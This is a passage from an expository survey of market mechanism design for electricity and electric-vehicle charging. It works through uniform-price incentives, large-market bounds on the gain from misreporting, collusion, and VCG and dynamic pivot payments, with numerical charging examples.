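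Milgrom and Watt propose to drop uplift. Sellers receive a price p, buyers pay (1 + α)p, and everyone gets the plan they like best at the price they face. Production may exceed consumption, and the markup α pays for the excess. In the four-bid example, the plant could receive $30 for each of its 100 MWh. The first buyer would pay about $33.33 for each of 90 MWh, if the power is worth that much to the buyer, which adds up to the plant's $3,000. The markup is 11 per cent, the second buyer gets nothing and 10 MWh go to waste.

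This is a poor result in a market with one plant, but the waste depends on the size of the largest lumps, not on the number of participants. Milgrom and Watt construct a markup mechanism whose percentage loss is at most inversely proportional to the number of participants. They assume that unwanted output can be thrown away for free, which they acknowledge may be false for electricity. They also report tests by Ahunbay and colleagues on European spot markets. Computing markups was considerably faster than the standard method and the welfare loss was small, while uplift led to substantial budget shortfalls. The tests assumed honest reports, which favours uplift, because producers have more reason to exaggerate their costs under uplift. *Solving Large-Scale Electricity Market Pricing Problems in Polynomial Time* (2023) applies a version of the markup mechanism to electricity that first checks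 whether an ordinary competitive equilibrium exists.

An exact equilibrium price often exists. *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* (Hübner, 2025) examined the European day-ahead auction in nine countries on 281 days in 2023. Such a price existed on more than 80 per cent of days in Austria, Switzerland and Poland, but on fewer than 20 per cent in France, Germany and Great Britain. Countries with a larger share of divisible bids tended to have an equilibrium more often (rank correlation 0.83).

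Hübner explains the pattern with a market in which buyers need exactly 5 units. Some suppliers are divisible and can produce any amount up to 2 units, while the others can produce only 0 or 2. The two cheapest suppliers produce 2 units each, so the third cheapest has to produce 1. An equilibrium price exists exactly when this third supplier is divisible. If costs are random and unrelated to divisibility, the probability of this is the share of divisible suppliers in the market. Hübner notes that real bids are not random in this way, but the example shows why a market with many indivisible participants can still clear at one price, since only the participant at the margin has to be divisible.

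Financial traders can play this role. In PJM, they buy or sell a day ahead and reverse the trade on the spot market, and their bids are divisible and cluster near the market price. In the four-bid example, a trader willing to buy 10 MWh at $30 would make $30 an exact equilibrium price. When PJM introduced a fee on such trades in 2020, their volume fell substantially. Stevens and colleagues found that real-time side payments rose by 80 per cent after the fee, and that day-ahead side payments became 10 per cent more likely. This evidence comes from one policy change in one market, but it is consistent with earlier simulations of PJM with and without financial bids. Among households, batteries and slow car chargers are natural candidates for this role because their owners can take a little more or a little less power at the going price, whereas dishwashers run at full power or not at all.

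## Why a single agent gains little by misreporting

The argument for honest reporting has so far assumed that agents are price takers. But the coordinator computes the prices from the reports, so no agent in a finite population is strictly a price taker. A car owner who understands the rule may understate a need, bring the price down a little and pay less for every unit. Li and colleagues model agents who anticipate how their reports will move the prices, and their central result is that such agents gain very little from misreporting when the population is large.

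### The bound and its proof

Suppose that no single report can change any period's price by more than ε₁, whatever the other agents report. Then truthful reporting is an ε-dominant strategy with

ε = K(C₁C₃ + C₂)·ε₁.

K is the number of periods. C₁ is the most that an agent's utility in one period can change per unit of change in its purchases. C₂ is the most that this utility can change per unit of change in the price. It equals the largest quantity the agent might buy, because a price rise of 1 adds 1 to the cost of every unit. C₃ is the most that the price response can change per unit of change in the prices. These constants exist if the functions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they never jump or become infinitely steep.

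Let p be the prices that follow from a truthful report and p′ those that follow from a lie. The proof compares three outcomes for the agent:

1. the plan for its true type at prices p, which is what honesty brings;
2. the plan for the false type at prices p, which nobody receives and which serves only as a stepping stone;
3. the plan for the false type at prices p′, which is what the lie brings.

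Going from outcome 1 to outcome 2 cannot help the agent, because the price response for its true type is by definition its best plan at p. Going from outcome 2 to outcome 3 changes only the prices, each by at most ε₁, and the agent's purchases then change by at most C₃ε₁. Per period, the change in purchases is worth at most C₁C₃ε₁ and the change in prices at most C₂ε₁, so over K periods the agent gains at most ε by lying. The other agents' reports affect the argument only through the prices, so the bound holds whether or not they are honest.

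Li and colleagues define the constant C₁ by the effect of the current purchase on current utility. C₁ also has to cover the accumulated effects of earlier purchases, because these change the state, on which utility also depends. For example, if a battery keeps its charge and the owner buys 0.1 units more in each of 24 hours, the charge in the last hour is 2.4 units higher.

The theorem is useful only if ε₁ is small. For linear dynamics and quadratic values, Li and colleagues show that ε₁ is at most C₄/N, where C₄ does not depend on N. Each agent's demand is linear in the prices, with slopes that stay within fixed limits, so a price rise of 1 reduces the total demand of N agents by an amount proportional to N. One false report shifts total demand by a bounded amount, so a price change of order 1/N offsets it. For other dynamics, Li and colleagues leave the size of ε₁ to future work.

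### The best lie in the charging example

In the charging example, an owner with first-period target d₁ buys d₁ − p₁ + 1 units in the first period when the second-period price is 1. The average purchase must equal the capacity of 3 per owner, so p₁ is the average reported target minus 2. If everyone reports 4, the price is 2. If one of the N owners instead reports 4 − δ, the average falls by δ/N and the price falls to 2 − δ/N. The second period still has spare capacity and its price stays at 1, so lying about the second target changes neither price and only gives the owner a worse plan.

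The lie changes the owner's utility by

3δ/N + δ²/(2N²) − δ²/2.

The first term is the saving on the 3 units that the owner would have bought anyway. The second is the small extra benefit of being able to buy more at the lower price. The third is the loss from misreporting, because the coordinator assigns the plan for an owner with a target of 4 − δ, which leaves the real owner δ units short of what they would like to buy at the new price.

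The gain is largest at δ = 3N/(N² − 1), where it equals

9/(2(N² − 1)).

With 10 owners, an owner's best lie is to understate the target by 0.30, which gains the owner 0.045. With 100 owners, the best lie is to understate it by 0.03, which gains the owner 0.00045 on a bill of 8.

This gain shrinks like 1/N², while the theorem's bound shrinks only like 1/N. The bound covers the largest lie the rules permit and leaves out the cost of the distorted plan to the liar. In the example, a lie saves 3δ/N and costs δ²/2, so the best lie gets smaller as the population grows.

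ε-dominance also requires the gain to be small for other reports by the other owners. An owner who would buy a units when honest can gain at most a²/(2(N² − 1)). The first price never falls below the marginal cost of 1, at which the owner buys 4 units, so the gain is at most 8/(N² − 1). This holds for any targets the others report, as long as the second period keeps spare capacity and the owner is a buyer in the first.

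Rebating the surplus according to the other owners' purchases further weakens the incentive to misreport, because an owner who pushes the price down also reduces their own rebate. The largest possible gain falls to 1/(2(N² + 1)), about a ninth of what it was.

### The coordinator must enforce the allocation

The cost term δ²/2 exists only because the owner has to accept the plan that matches the report. If the coordinator instead used the reports to set the prices and then let everyone buy freely, an owner could understate the target by δ, wait for the price to fall to 2 − δ/N and buy 3 + δ/N units. The gain would be 3δ/N + δ²/(2N²), which has no cost term and rises with δ. An owner who claimed a target of 0 would gain about 0.12 when N is 100 and 1.28 when N is 10.

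This lie also overloads the network, because the coordinator sets the price so that reported demand equals 3N units, but actual demand is 3N + δ. If all owners claimed a target of 0, the coordinator would expect no first-period purchases at a price of 1 and announce that price. The owners would then buy 4N units, a third more than capacity. So such a market has to meter and limit each car's charging according to its report.

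### Capacity and the number of periods

The effect of one report keeps shrinking only if the number of agents who respond to the price keeps growing. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, shows that the relevant agents are the active buyers, those who buy something at the going price. With a capacity of 3 units per owner, every owner in the example is active.

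Suppose instead that first-period capacity stayed at 30 units while the population grew, that the second period had ample power, and that first-period targets were spread evenly between 3 and 5. An empty car cannot sell, so the price would rise until only the owners with the highest targets bought. The number of buyers would be √(30N), or about 55 of 100 owners and 548 of 10,000. A hundredfold increase in the population would therefore cut one buyer's influence on the price only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if capacity grew in proportion to N.

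A longer horizon weakens the bound. K appears in the formula for ε both directly and through C₄, which is proportional to the number of entries in a report. In the linear-quadratic model, a report contains one number for how the state carries over and three for each period, or 3K + 1 in all. Going from 2 periods to 24 multiplies K(3K + 1) by about 125, even if nothing else changes. A population large enough to make ε negligible for a two-period market may therefore be too small to guarantee anything for a day of hourly prices.

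The charging example shows how much of this increase is real. Suppose that all K periods are full. A unit bought in period k raises the charge in that period and every later one, so the price in period k is the sum, from k to the end, of the gaps between the average target and the average charge. An owner who understates every target by δ lowers the last price by δ/N and the first price by Kδ/N. If yₖ is the owner's charge at the end of period k, the best gain is

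(y₁² + y₂² + … + y_K²)/(2(N² − 1)).

For a car that takes in 6 units over 24 hours at an even rate, the gain is about 153/(N² − 1), or 0.015 with 100 owners and 0.00015 with 1,000. The gain with 100 owners is 34 times that in the two-period example, partly because the owner now cares about the charge in 24 periods instead of two.

### Groups and large buyers

A large population offers no protection against agents who act together. Suppose that a share s of the owners all understate their first-period targets by δ. The price falls by sδ, and the calculation is the same as before with s in place of 1/N. The best gain per member is

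9s²/(2(1 − s²)).

This formula holds up to s = ½, where the price reaches the marginal cost of 1 and can fall no further. It no longer depends on the number of owners, so a group with a tenth of a million cars gains as much per member as a single owner among ten.

| Share of owners in the group | Understatement per member | First-period price | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
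| 1% | 0.03 | 1.9997 | 0.00045 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.97 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| 24% | 0.76 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |

Outsiders gain more than members because they pay the lower price without giving up any charging. A voluntary cartel is therefore fragile, since each member would do better by leaving and reporting honestly. An aggregator, a company that manages many customers' cars under contract, does not have this problem because it submits all the reports itself.

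Collusion also makes the plan less efficient, although the coordinator bears most of the loss through lower revenue. When half the owners collude, each member charges 2 units in the first period and each outsider charges 4, whereas the efficient plan gives everyone 3. Total value falls by ½ per owner. If all owners collude, everyone still gets 3 units and the cartel only captures the surplus. Under the rebate described above, the owners already receive that surplus, so they would gain nothing by colluding.

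Baisa and Burkett (2017), in *Large Multi-Unit Auctions with a Large Bidder*, assume that one large bidder wants a sizeable part of the supply and that many small bidders are each too small to affect the price. Under a uniform price, bidding its true value is a weakly dominant strategy for each small bidder. The large bidder acts like a monopsonist, a single buyer who knows that buying more raises the price of every unit. If the small bidders would leave it S(B) units when it bids B, and each unit is worth v to it, it chooses B to maximise S(B)·(v − B).

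Suppose, for example, that the supply is 1 unit and that the small bidders together want 1 unit, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a large bidder bids B, the small bidders with values below B drop out, which leaves B units for the large bidder. A large bidder that values each unit at 0.8 could bid honestly, win 0.8 units at a price of 0.8 and make no profit. If it bids B instead, its profit is B(0.8 − B), which is highest at B = 0.4. It then wins 0.4 units, half as many as in the efficient allocation, and makes a profit of 0.16.

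Charging each winner its own bid does not solve the problem. Baisa and Burkett prove that the large bidder prefers that format, because the small bidders then bid below their values, which leaves it more units at any bid it makes. They also cite evidence that large bidders are common. In the Texas electricity spot market, where companies compete to sell power, the largest bidder controlled 24 per cent of distribution. A group of car owners with that share would gain 0.27 per member, or 3 per cent of the bill. In US Treasury auctions, primary dealers, a group of banks, received 46 to 76 per cent of competitive demand, but these banks compete with one another.

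### Strategy-proofness in the large

Strategy-proofness in the large, the weaker condition that Azevedo and Budish propose, also covers markets in which demand is not smooth. To state it exactly, let m be a probability distribution over reports, and let φₙ(t, m) be what an agent who reports type t can expect in a market of n agents when the other n − 1 reports come independently from m. A mechanism meets the condition if, for every ε > 0 and every m that gives each possible report some probability, there is a market size n₀ such that

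uₜ[φₙ(t, m)] ≥ uₜ[φₙ(t′, m)] − ε

for every n ≥ n₀, every true type t and every lie t′, where uₜ is the utility of type t. The agent averages over the others' reports and does not know them exactly. The size n₀ may also depend on m. In contrast to the Bayesian standard, though, honesty must be nearly optimal for every such distribution, so the agents do not need to agree on the right one.

The proof for uniform-price auctions splits the gain from a lie into two parts, much as Li and colleagues do. An agent of type t who reports t′ receives what type t′ receives, and also slightly changes the overall distribution of reports. The first effect never helps under a uniform price, because the agent could have bought the quantity t′ receives at the same price but preferred its own. Economists call such a mechanism envy-free. The second effect vanishes as the number of agents n grows, because one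 report changes the distribution by much less than the random variation in the others. Azevedo and Budish show that the possible gain from lying in an envy-free mechanism shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

In one example from the literature, an auction offers 2 units per bidder. Each bidder wants 4 units and values them at either $100 or $25 each, with equal probability. The price is $100 if at least half the bidders report $100, and $25 otherwise. One bidder's report changes the price only if the other bidders' $100 reports are exactly one short of that half. The probability of this is about 8 per cent with 100 bidders and 0.8 per cent with 10,000, so it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bidders.

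In a pay-as-bid auction, the first effect does help. Suppose bids are whole numbers and the lowest winning bid settles at 6. A bidder with a value of 10 can bid 7 instead of 10, win just as surely and save 3 per unit. Consistent with this, the empirical studies of government securities auctions that Azevedo and Budish cite found that bidders shaded their bids considerably in pay-as-bid auctions but only negligibly in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. In the charging example with 13 owners, the most an owner can gain by lying is 0.027.

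### Why the demand curve has to slope

In the knife-edge cases mentioned earlier, a bidder can still gain a lot by misreporting in a uniform-price auction. In an example from Azevedo and Budish, an auction offers 2 units per bidder, and all but one of the bidders report that they want 2 units at $100 each. If the last bidder also asks for 2, demand equals supply and the price is $100. If that bidder asks for only 1, one unit is left over and the price falls to $0. A bidder who wants 2 units and values each at $100 therefore makes no profit by reporting honestly and $100 by asking for 1, even with a million other bidders.

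This result differs from the theorem of Li and colleagues, which limits the gain from lying whatever the others report, because the two make different assumptions about demand. In the auction, all the other bidders want the same quantity at any price up to $100, so no price below $100 brings in a buyer for the leftover unit. In the linear-quadratic model, every agent buys a little more when the price falls a little, so a small price cut clears the market.

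Watt calls the condition that makes the difference strong monotonicity. Let a and a′ be an agent's purchases at the price lists p and p′. The agent's demand is strongly monotone if, for some fixed m > 0,

(a′ − a)·(p − p′) ≥ m‖p − p′‖²

for all price lists at which the agent buys something, where ‖p − p′‖ is the distance between the two lists. With one period, this requires demand to rise by at least m for each unit by which the price falls.

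To see why this limits one agent's influence, suppose that a lie changes the prices from p to p′ and the liar's own purchases by Δ. Adding the inequality over the other N − 1 agents shows that their total purchases change by at least (N − 1)m‖p − p′‖ in the direction of the price cut. The coordinator does not supply more at lower prices, so the extra units can come only from the liar, who gave up at most ‖Δ‖. Therefore

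‖p − p′‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖/((N − 1)m).

Each agent can buy only a limited amount, so its influence on prices is of order 1/N. In the charging example, m is 0.38. For the same kind of car with 24 periods, m is 0.004, because raising all prices together reduces purchases only in the last period. This also suggests that long horizons need larger populations.

The theorem of Li and colleagues also depends on limits to what agents may report. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) gives an example, taken from Jeroen Swinkels, of an auction without such limits. It sells k units to k bidders at a uniform price equal to the highest losing bid. Each bidder wants up to 2 units and values each at between 2 and 3. Suppose every bidder bids their true value for the first unit and 0 for the second. Each then gets 1 unit at a price of 0. To win a second unit, a bidder would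 have to outbid someone who bid at least 2, which would raise the price of both units to at least 2. The bidder would pay at least 4 in total to gain a unit worth at most 3, so nobody changes their bid. The bidders' average value is 2.67, while the best allocation would give 2.75, and the gap does not close as k grows.

Because of the bids of 0, demand is the same at every price between 0 and 2. A direct mechanism that accepts only reports within realistic limits excludes such bids. Feldman and colleagues instead assume that each bidder fails to turn up with some small probability, and prove that the welfare of every Bayesian equilibrium then approaches the optimum as the market grows. If some bidders in the example failed to turn up, units would be left over, and a bidder who had bid a little for a second unit would get one for free.

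An appliance that is either on or off violates strong monotonicity, since its demand jumps at the price where it switches. Watt shows that it is enough for expected demand to be strongly monotone, which happens if agents differ enough in their switching prices. If agents' values are drawn independently from such a distribution, no agent can gain more than roughly 1/N by misreporting, except with probability roughly 1/N. This guarantee holds for the realised reports as well as on average. It is stronger than the 1/√N bound of Azevedo and Budish, but it applies only to competitive equilibrium prices.

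The 1,000 dishwashers from the previous section, whose owners value a run at different amounts up to 10, illustrate the difference. The price has to lie between the 500th and 501st highest values per unit, which are 2.505 and 2.50, so an owner whose machine runs can push it down by at most half a cent per unit. Because the owners' values vary, a single price can clear the market and no one owner can move it much.

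### From Hurwicz to reference economies

Hurwicz pointed out in 1972 that agents in a finite market can gain by misreporting their demand. In 1976 Roberts and Postlewaite showed that this gain tends to zero as the market grows, provided that the equilibrium prices change continuously with the agents' demands at the limit. The $100 auction fails this condition, because a tiny change in demand moves the price from $100 to $0. Watt notes that the condition is hard to check from what a coordinator knows about the agents, because it concerns prices. Watt also notes that Roberts and Postlewaite did not study how fast the gain shrinks. The slope condition addresses both problems.

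*Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) applies the same reasoning to assigning indivisible goods, such as dormitory rooms over several years, without payments. The designer fixes a reference economy, which specifies the share of each type in the population and the resources per person. An agent's gain from lying is then at most a constant times (e + 1/N), where e is the distance between the reported economy and the reference economy. The bound holds for the actual reports, honest or not, rather than on average, but the designer must know roughly what the population looks like before collecting any reports.

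### Small gains for each agent and the behaviour of all

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object that all such guarantees limit only what each agent can gain individually by lying. Relying on them requires assuming that people are content with a nearly optimal strategy. Honesty may not be exactly optimal for anyone, and if even a small fraction of agents lie for a small gain, the outcome could differ substantially from the prediction.

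The charging example supports this objection when owners buy freely after the price announcement. Each of 100 owners then gains only about 0.12 by claiming a target of 0, but the network is overloaded by a third if they all do so. When the coordinator enforces the allocation, misreporting does little harm even if everyone does it. In the equilibrium of that reporting game, an owner who buys *a* units understates the first-period target by *a*/(N − 1). With 100 identical owners, everyone understates by 0.03, the first price falls from 2 to 1.97, and everybody still gets 3 units. If half the owners have a target of 5 and the other half a target of 3, the first group gets 3.99 units instead of 4 and the second 2.01 instead of 2, a loss of 0.00005 per owner.

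Nguyen and colleagues propose a stronger criterion, uniform strategyproofness, which requires that the probability that honesty is an exactly dominant strategy for all agents at once approach 1 as the market grows. They meet it with a mechanism that allocates goods using artificial money. The mechanism counts the agents who report each type, rounds each count up to the next point on a grid with a fixed step and a random starting point, and computes prices from the rounded counts. Unless a count lies next to a grid point, no single report changes the rounded counts, so every agent is an exact price taker.

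A coarser grid gives more protection but makes the prices less accurate, because rounding adds imaginary agents to the population for which the mechanism computes them. Car owners with two targets and ten possible levels for each have 100 possible types. By a simple estimate, the grid step must be 20,000 to keep the probability that any count lies next to a grid point below 1 per cent. Rounding adds about 10,000 imaginary owners per type, or a million in total, so the method would suit only a population of many millions. With 24 hourly targets there would be 10²⁴ types, more than any population could fill. For reports as detailed as those in the model of Li and colleagues, the available guarantee is still the approximate one, which relies on agents not pursuing very small gains.

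## Charging each agent for the cost it imposes on others

A coordinator that may charge agents different amounts per unit can make truthful reporting exactly optimal in a population of any size. It can do this with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. In the best-known version, each agent makes a pivot payment equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

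### The payment in one period

Suppose a charging station has one free slot, which drivers A, B and C value at 10, 6 and 4. The efficient plan gives the slot to A. Without A, B would get it, so A's presence costs the others 6, and A pays 6. B and C impose no cost on the others and pay nothing. B could win only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay 10 for a slot worth 6.

In the general case, let a*(r) be the plan that maximises total reported value minus supply cost when the reports are r. Let S₋ᵢ(r₋ᵢ) be the highest total that the coordinator could reach without agent i. The pivot payment is

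Tᵢ(r) = S₋ᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − [Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*(r), rⱼ) − σ(a*(r))],

where vⱼ is agent j's value and σ is the cost of supply. The bracket is the welfare of everyone else when agent i takes part, and it includes the coordinator's supply bill.

An agent of true type θᵢ that reports rᵢ gets the value vᵢ(a*(r), θᵢ) and pays Tᵢ(r). Its utility is therefore

[vᵢ(a*(r), θᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*(r), rⱼ) − σ(a*(r))] − S₋ᵢ(r₋ᵢ).

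The agent's report does not affect the last term, and it affects the bracket only through the plan the coordinator chooses. If the agent truthfully reports θᵢ, the coordinator chooses the plan that maximizes the bracket, so no other report can do better. This holds whatever the others report, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

The proof still works if any function of the other agents' reports replaces S₋ᵢ. Payments of this form are called Groves payments. Novikov (2026) notes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that if the range of possible types is rich enough, no other payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy and the plan efficient.

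The pivot version also gives agents a reason to take part. An honest agent's utility equals the total welfare with it minus the total welfare without it. This difference is never negative, because the coordinator could always give the agent nothing, so joining never makes the agent worse off. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) proves the corresponding result for electricity markets, where every Groves payment makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy and the pivot version also ensures that bidders do not lose by bidding.

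Pivot payments can be used even when no price supports the efficient plan, as in the example with 1,000 identical dishwashers and 1,001 units of capacity. The coordinator can run 500 machines and charge each of their owners 10. If one of these owners were absent, another machine would run instead at the same supply cost, and its owner would get a value of 10 from it.

### A plan for several periods, paid as one sum

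The same proof covers several periods if each agent reports once, at the start. In *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ma and Kumar (2019) have each agent report its value function, state equation and starting state. The coordinator then computes the plan for the whole horizon, treating each agent's sequence of actions as a single choice. It charges each agent a lump sum equal to the total loss that agent imposes on the others over all periods.

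An agent could also lie about its dynamics, for example by claiming that its battery charges faster than it does. If the resulting plan is physically impossible for the agent, Ma and Kumar set the agent's utility to minus infinity, so it cannot gain from the lie. In a real market, this corresponds to a heavy penalty for not following the plan.

In the charging example, the payment works out as follows. Each of the N owners gets 3 units in the first period and 2 in the second. Without owner i, the supply cost falls by 5, and the other N − 1 owners can share i's 3 first-period units. They move purchases from the second period to the first, which costs nothing extra. The first bit of extra charge is worth 1 per unit to them, and the value falls as they approach their target of 4. Their total gain is 3 − 9/(2(N − 1)), as long as N is at least 4. The pivot payment is therefore

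5 + 3 − 9/(2(N − 1)) = 8 − 9/(2(N − 1)).

Under the uniform prices of 2 and 1, every owner pays 8.

| Owners | Pivot payment | Uniform-price payment | Gap | Best gain from lying under the uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.50 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 7.955 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.00045 |
| 1,000 | 7.9955 | 8 | 0.0045 | 0.0000045 |

The gap between the payments shrinks like 1/N, so in a large population switching to a single price adds little to each bill. The gain from lying shrinks faster, like 1/N². Zhang and Vasal (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Large Scale Network Utility Maximization*, find the same pattern for a network operator that shares out capacity such as bandwidth. As the number of users grows, each user's pivot payment approaches the shadow price times that user's consumption. If the operator charges this simpler amount instead, the gain from misreporting falls like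 1/N². The operator also solves only one optimisation problem, whereas pivot payments require N + 1, one for the full population and one without each user.

*Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) explains the gap by showing that the pivot payment is the integral of a market-clearing price. For each amount agent i could receive, from zero up to its actual allocation, this is the price at which the other agents would clear the market for the rest. With 10 owners, the first-period price starts at 1.67 and reaches 2 at the third unit, so an owner pays 2 only for the last bit and about 1.83 per unit on average.

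Each owner in effect faces a price schedule that depends only on the others' reports. With 10 owners, an owner's best lie under the uniform price is to understate the first-period target by 0.30. Under pivot payments, the same lie leaves that owner about 0.04 worse off.

Unit prices then differ between owners. If five of the ten owners have a first-period target of 5 and the other five a target of 3, each owner in the first group buys 4 units in that period at an average of 1.78 per unit, and each owner in the second group buys 2 units at 1.89. Owners who buy more pay less per unit because they move the others' clearing price further. Li and colleagues avoid VCG because of such differences in unit price.

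### The dynamic pivot mechanism

A household may learn in the afternoon that it needs the car that evening, so one report in the morning isn't enough. With repeated reports, an agent can base a later lie on what it has learned about the others, and a proof for a single round doesn't cover this. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the pivot payment to repeated reports.

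In each period k, agent i privately observes its current state θᵢ,ₖ and reports it. The coordinator then chooses an allocation and collects payments. The agent's next state is random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the allocation. Given the allocations, the agents' states are independent of one another. Everyone knows the probabilities and discounts the next period by the same factor δ < 1.

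Let S(θₖ) be the highest expected discounted total value from period k on, when the agents' states are θₖ. Let S₋ᵢ(θₖ) be the same total without agent i. The marginal contribution of agent i is

Mᵢ(θₖ) = S(θₖ) − S₋ᵢ(θₖ).

The flow marginal contribution mᵢ(θₖ) is the part of Mᵢ that belongs to period k:

Mᵢ(θₖ) = mᵢ(θₖ) + δ·E[Mᵢ(θₖ₊₁)].

The coordinator sets the payment so that the agent keeps exactly this part, which means Tᵢ(θₖ) = vᵢ(a*, θᵢ,ₖ) − mᵢ(θₖ). Here a* is the efficient allocation for the period, and a₋ᵢ* is the one that the coordinator would choose without agent i. Written out, the payment is

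Tᵢ(θₖ) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ [vⱼ(a₋ᵢ*, θⱼ,ₖ) − vⱼ(a*, θⱼ,ₖ)] + δ·(E[S₋ᵢ(θₖ₊₁) | a₋ᵢ*] − E[S₋ᵢ(θₖ₊₁) | a*]).

The sum is what the others lose today, and the term with δ is what they lose from tomorrow on, because today's allocation leaves them in a different position. For example, a neighbour's car that charges less this hour starts the next hour with less charge in its battery.

To see why honesty is optimal, suppose agent i will receive its marginal contribution from the next period on. Its utility from today on is then everyone's value today, plus δ times the best expected total from tomorrow on, minus S₋ᵢ(θₖ). Today's report affects this amount only through today's allocation, and an honest report leads to the allocation that maximises it. By a standard result in dynamic programming, an agent that cannot gain by lying in any single period cannot gain from a sequence of lies either.

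Bergemann and Välimäki call the property periodic ex post incentive compatibility. Reporting truthfully is a best response for any history and any current states of the other agents, provided that the others report truthfully. An agent would therefore not change its report if it saw the others' current states, though it may regret the report when new information arrives. This standard is weaker than requiring truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy, because the agent's future payoff depends on the others' later reports.

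After any history, an agent may leave for good, and the coordinator then follows the plan that is best for the others. No agent does better by leaving. Because a₋ᵢ* is by definition the best choice for the others, payments are never negative and the coordinator never needs a subsidy. The coordinator needs to commit only to the current period's payments, because the efficient plan remains efficient when the coordinator recomputes it later.

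Other payment schemes could give the same incentives, for example by postponing part of a payment with interest. Bergemann and Välimäki rule these out with an efficient exit condition, under which an agent that can no longer affect any allocation neither pays nor receives anything. They also assume diverse preferences, meaning that each agent might be of a type that wants nothing, now or later, or of a type that values one particular allocation today at any given amount and wants nothing afterwards. Then the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies the periodic ex post versions of truthfulness and participation. If a payment came later than in the pivot mechanism, the current price would be too low, and a type that cares only about today could take advantage of it and then leave. The agents in Li and colleagues' linear-quadratic model always want some path of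 charge, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to them.

The mechanism also assumes that the coordinator knows the probabilities with which states change. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) drops this assumption for a seller who runs a long series of auctions and uses a learning algorithm to find the mechanism during them. Efficiency, truthfulness and participation then hold only approximately, with high probability.

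### Three tasks, one at a time

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate the payments with a facility that can complete one task per period. Suppose drivers A, B and C each need one slot at a station that can serve one car per period. The slots are worth 10, 6 and 4 to them, respectively, and the discount factor is 0.9. The efficient order is A, B, C, which gives a total discounted value of 10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 4 = 18.64.

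Without A, B would go first and C second, for a total of 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. With A present, B and C together get 5.4 + 3.24 = 8.64, so A pays the difference, 0.96. The payment formula gives the same amount. B and C lose 6 today because B does not get the slot, but they gain 0.9 × (9.6 − 4) = 5.04 from tomorrow on because B's task is still waiting, and 6 − 5.04 = 0.96. B later delays only C and pays 4 − 3.6 = 0.40. C delays nobody and pays 0.

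An auction for a single slot would charge A 6, because B would lose the slot for good. If the station applied that rule in every period, A would gain by reporting a very low value. A would then go last, pay nothing and get 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, compared with 10 − 6 = 4 for reporting truthfully.

Ordinary ascending auctions, one per period, can also produce the payments of 0.96 and 0.40 if the bidders look ahead. B could win against C next period at a price of 0.40, so B bids at most 6 − 0.9 × (6 − 0.40) = 0.96 today, and A wins at that price.

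Such auctions can be inefficient if a bidder returns. Suppose A has a task worth 10 in every period forever, and B has a single task worth 6. The efficient plan always serves A, and A's pivot payment is 0.60 per period, the cost of delaying B by one period. In the auction, B would bid up to 6 in every period, so A would get 4 per period, or 40 in total. If A lets B win once, B leaves and A gets 0.9 × 100 = 90. A therefore lets B win, and total value falls from 100 to 96.

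In other settings, the pivot payment exceeds what the next bidder would get today. Bergemann and Välimäki also study a licence that a coordinator leases out one period at a time, where only the current holder learns more about its value. With two bidders, the winner pays the rival's current expected value. With more bidders, the winner pays more than the highest expected value among the others, because the winner also delays their chance to try the licence and pass it on if the first to hold it finds it less valuable than expected.

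### When pivot payments leave a deficit

Whether pivot payments cover the coordinator's costs depends on how much a uniform price would raise. As a buyer takes more, the others' clearing price rises until it reaches the uniform price, so its pivot payment is at most the uniform price times the quantity it buys. By the same reasoning, a seller receives at least the uniform price times the quantity it sells.

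In the charging example, the uniform price leaves a surplus of 3 per owner. With N owners, pivot payments reduce the total surplus by 9N/(2(N − 1)), which is always more than 4.5. For 10 owners, the surplus falls by 5, from 30 to 25. In a market where agents only buy and the coordinator sells, pivot payments always cover a convex supply cost.

If agents trade with one another, payments at the uniform price balance, so the pivot discounts create a deficit. In Myerson's example of a seller and a buyer, suppose the object is worth 0 to the seller and 100 to the buyer. The buyer's presence costs the seller nothing, so the buyer pays 0. The seller's presence makes the buyer 100 better off, so the seller receives 100, which the coordinator must cover. Competition reduces the deficit. With a second buyer who values the object at 60, the first buyer pays 60 and the deficit falls to 40. *Efficient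 Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020) gives the general formula for this case and notes that Vickrey had already seen the problem.

Ma and Kumar attribute the general result to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. No mechanism can guarantee all four of these properties at once:

- truth is a dominant strategy;
- the plan is efficient;
- no agent does worse by joining than by staying out;
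- the payments leave no deficit.

Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, states it for a group that chooses among several options, where each member may value each option at any amount.

Voluntary participation limits how much a Groves payment can charge. Suppose the coordinator replaces S₋ᵢ with another function hᵢ(r₋ᵢ), so that an honest agent's utility is S − hᵢ. An agent that adds nothing to total welfare will join only if hᵢ is at most S₋ᵢ. Since hᵢ cannot depend on the agent's own report, this limit applies to all its types. Pivot payments are therefore the highest that keep everyone willing to join, and if they leave a deficit, so does every other efficient rule with dominant-strategy truthfulness and voluntary participation.

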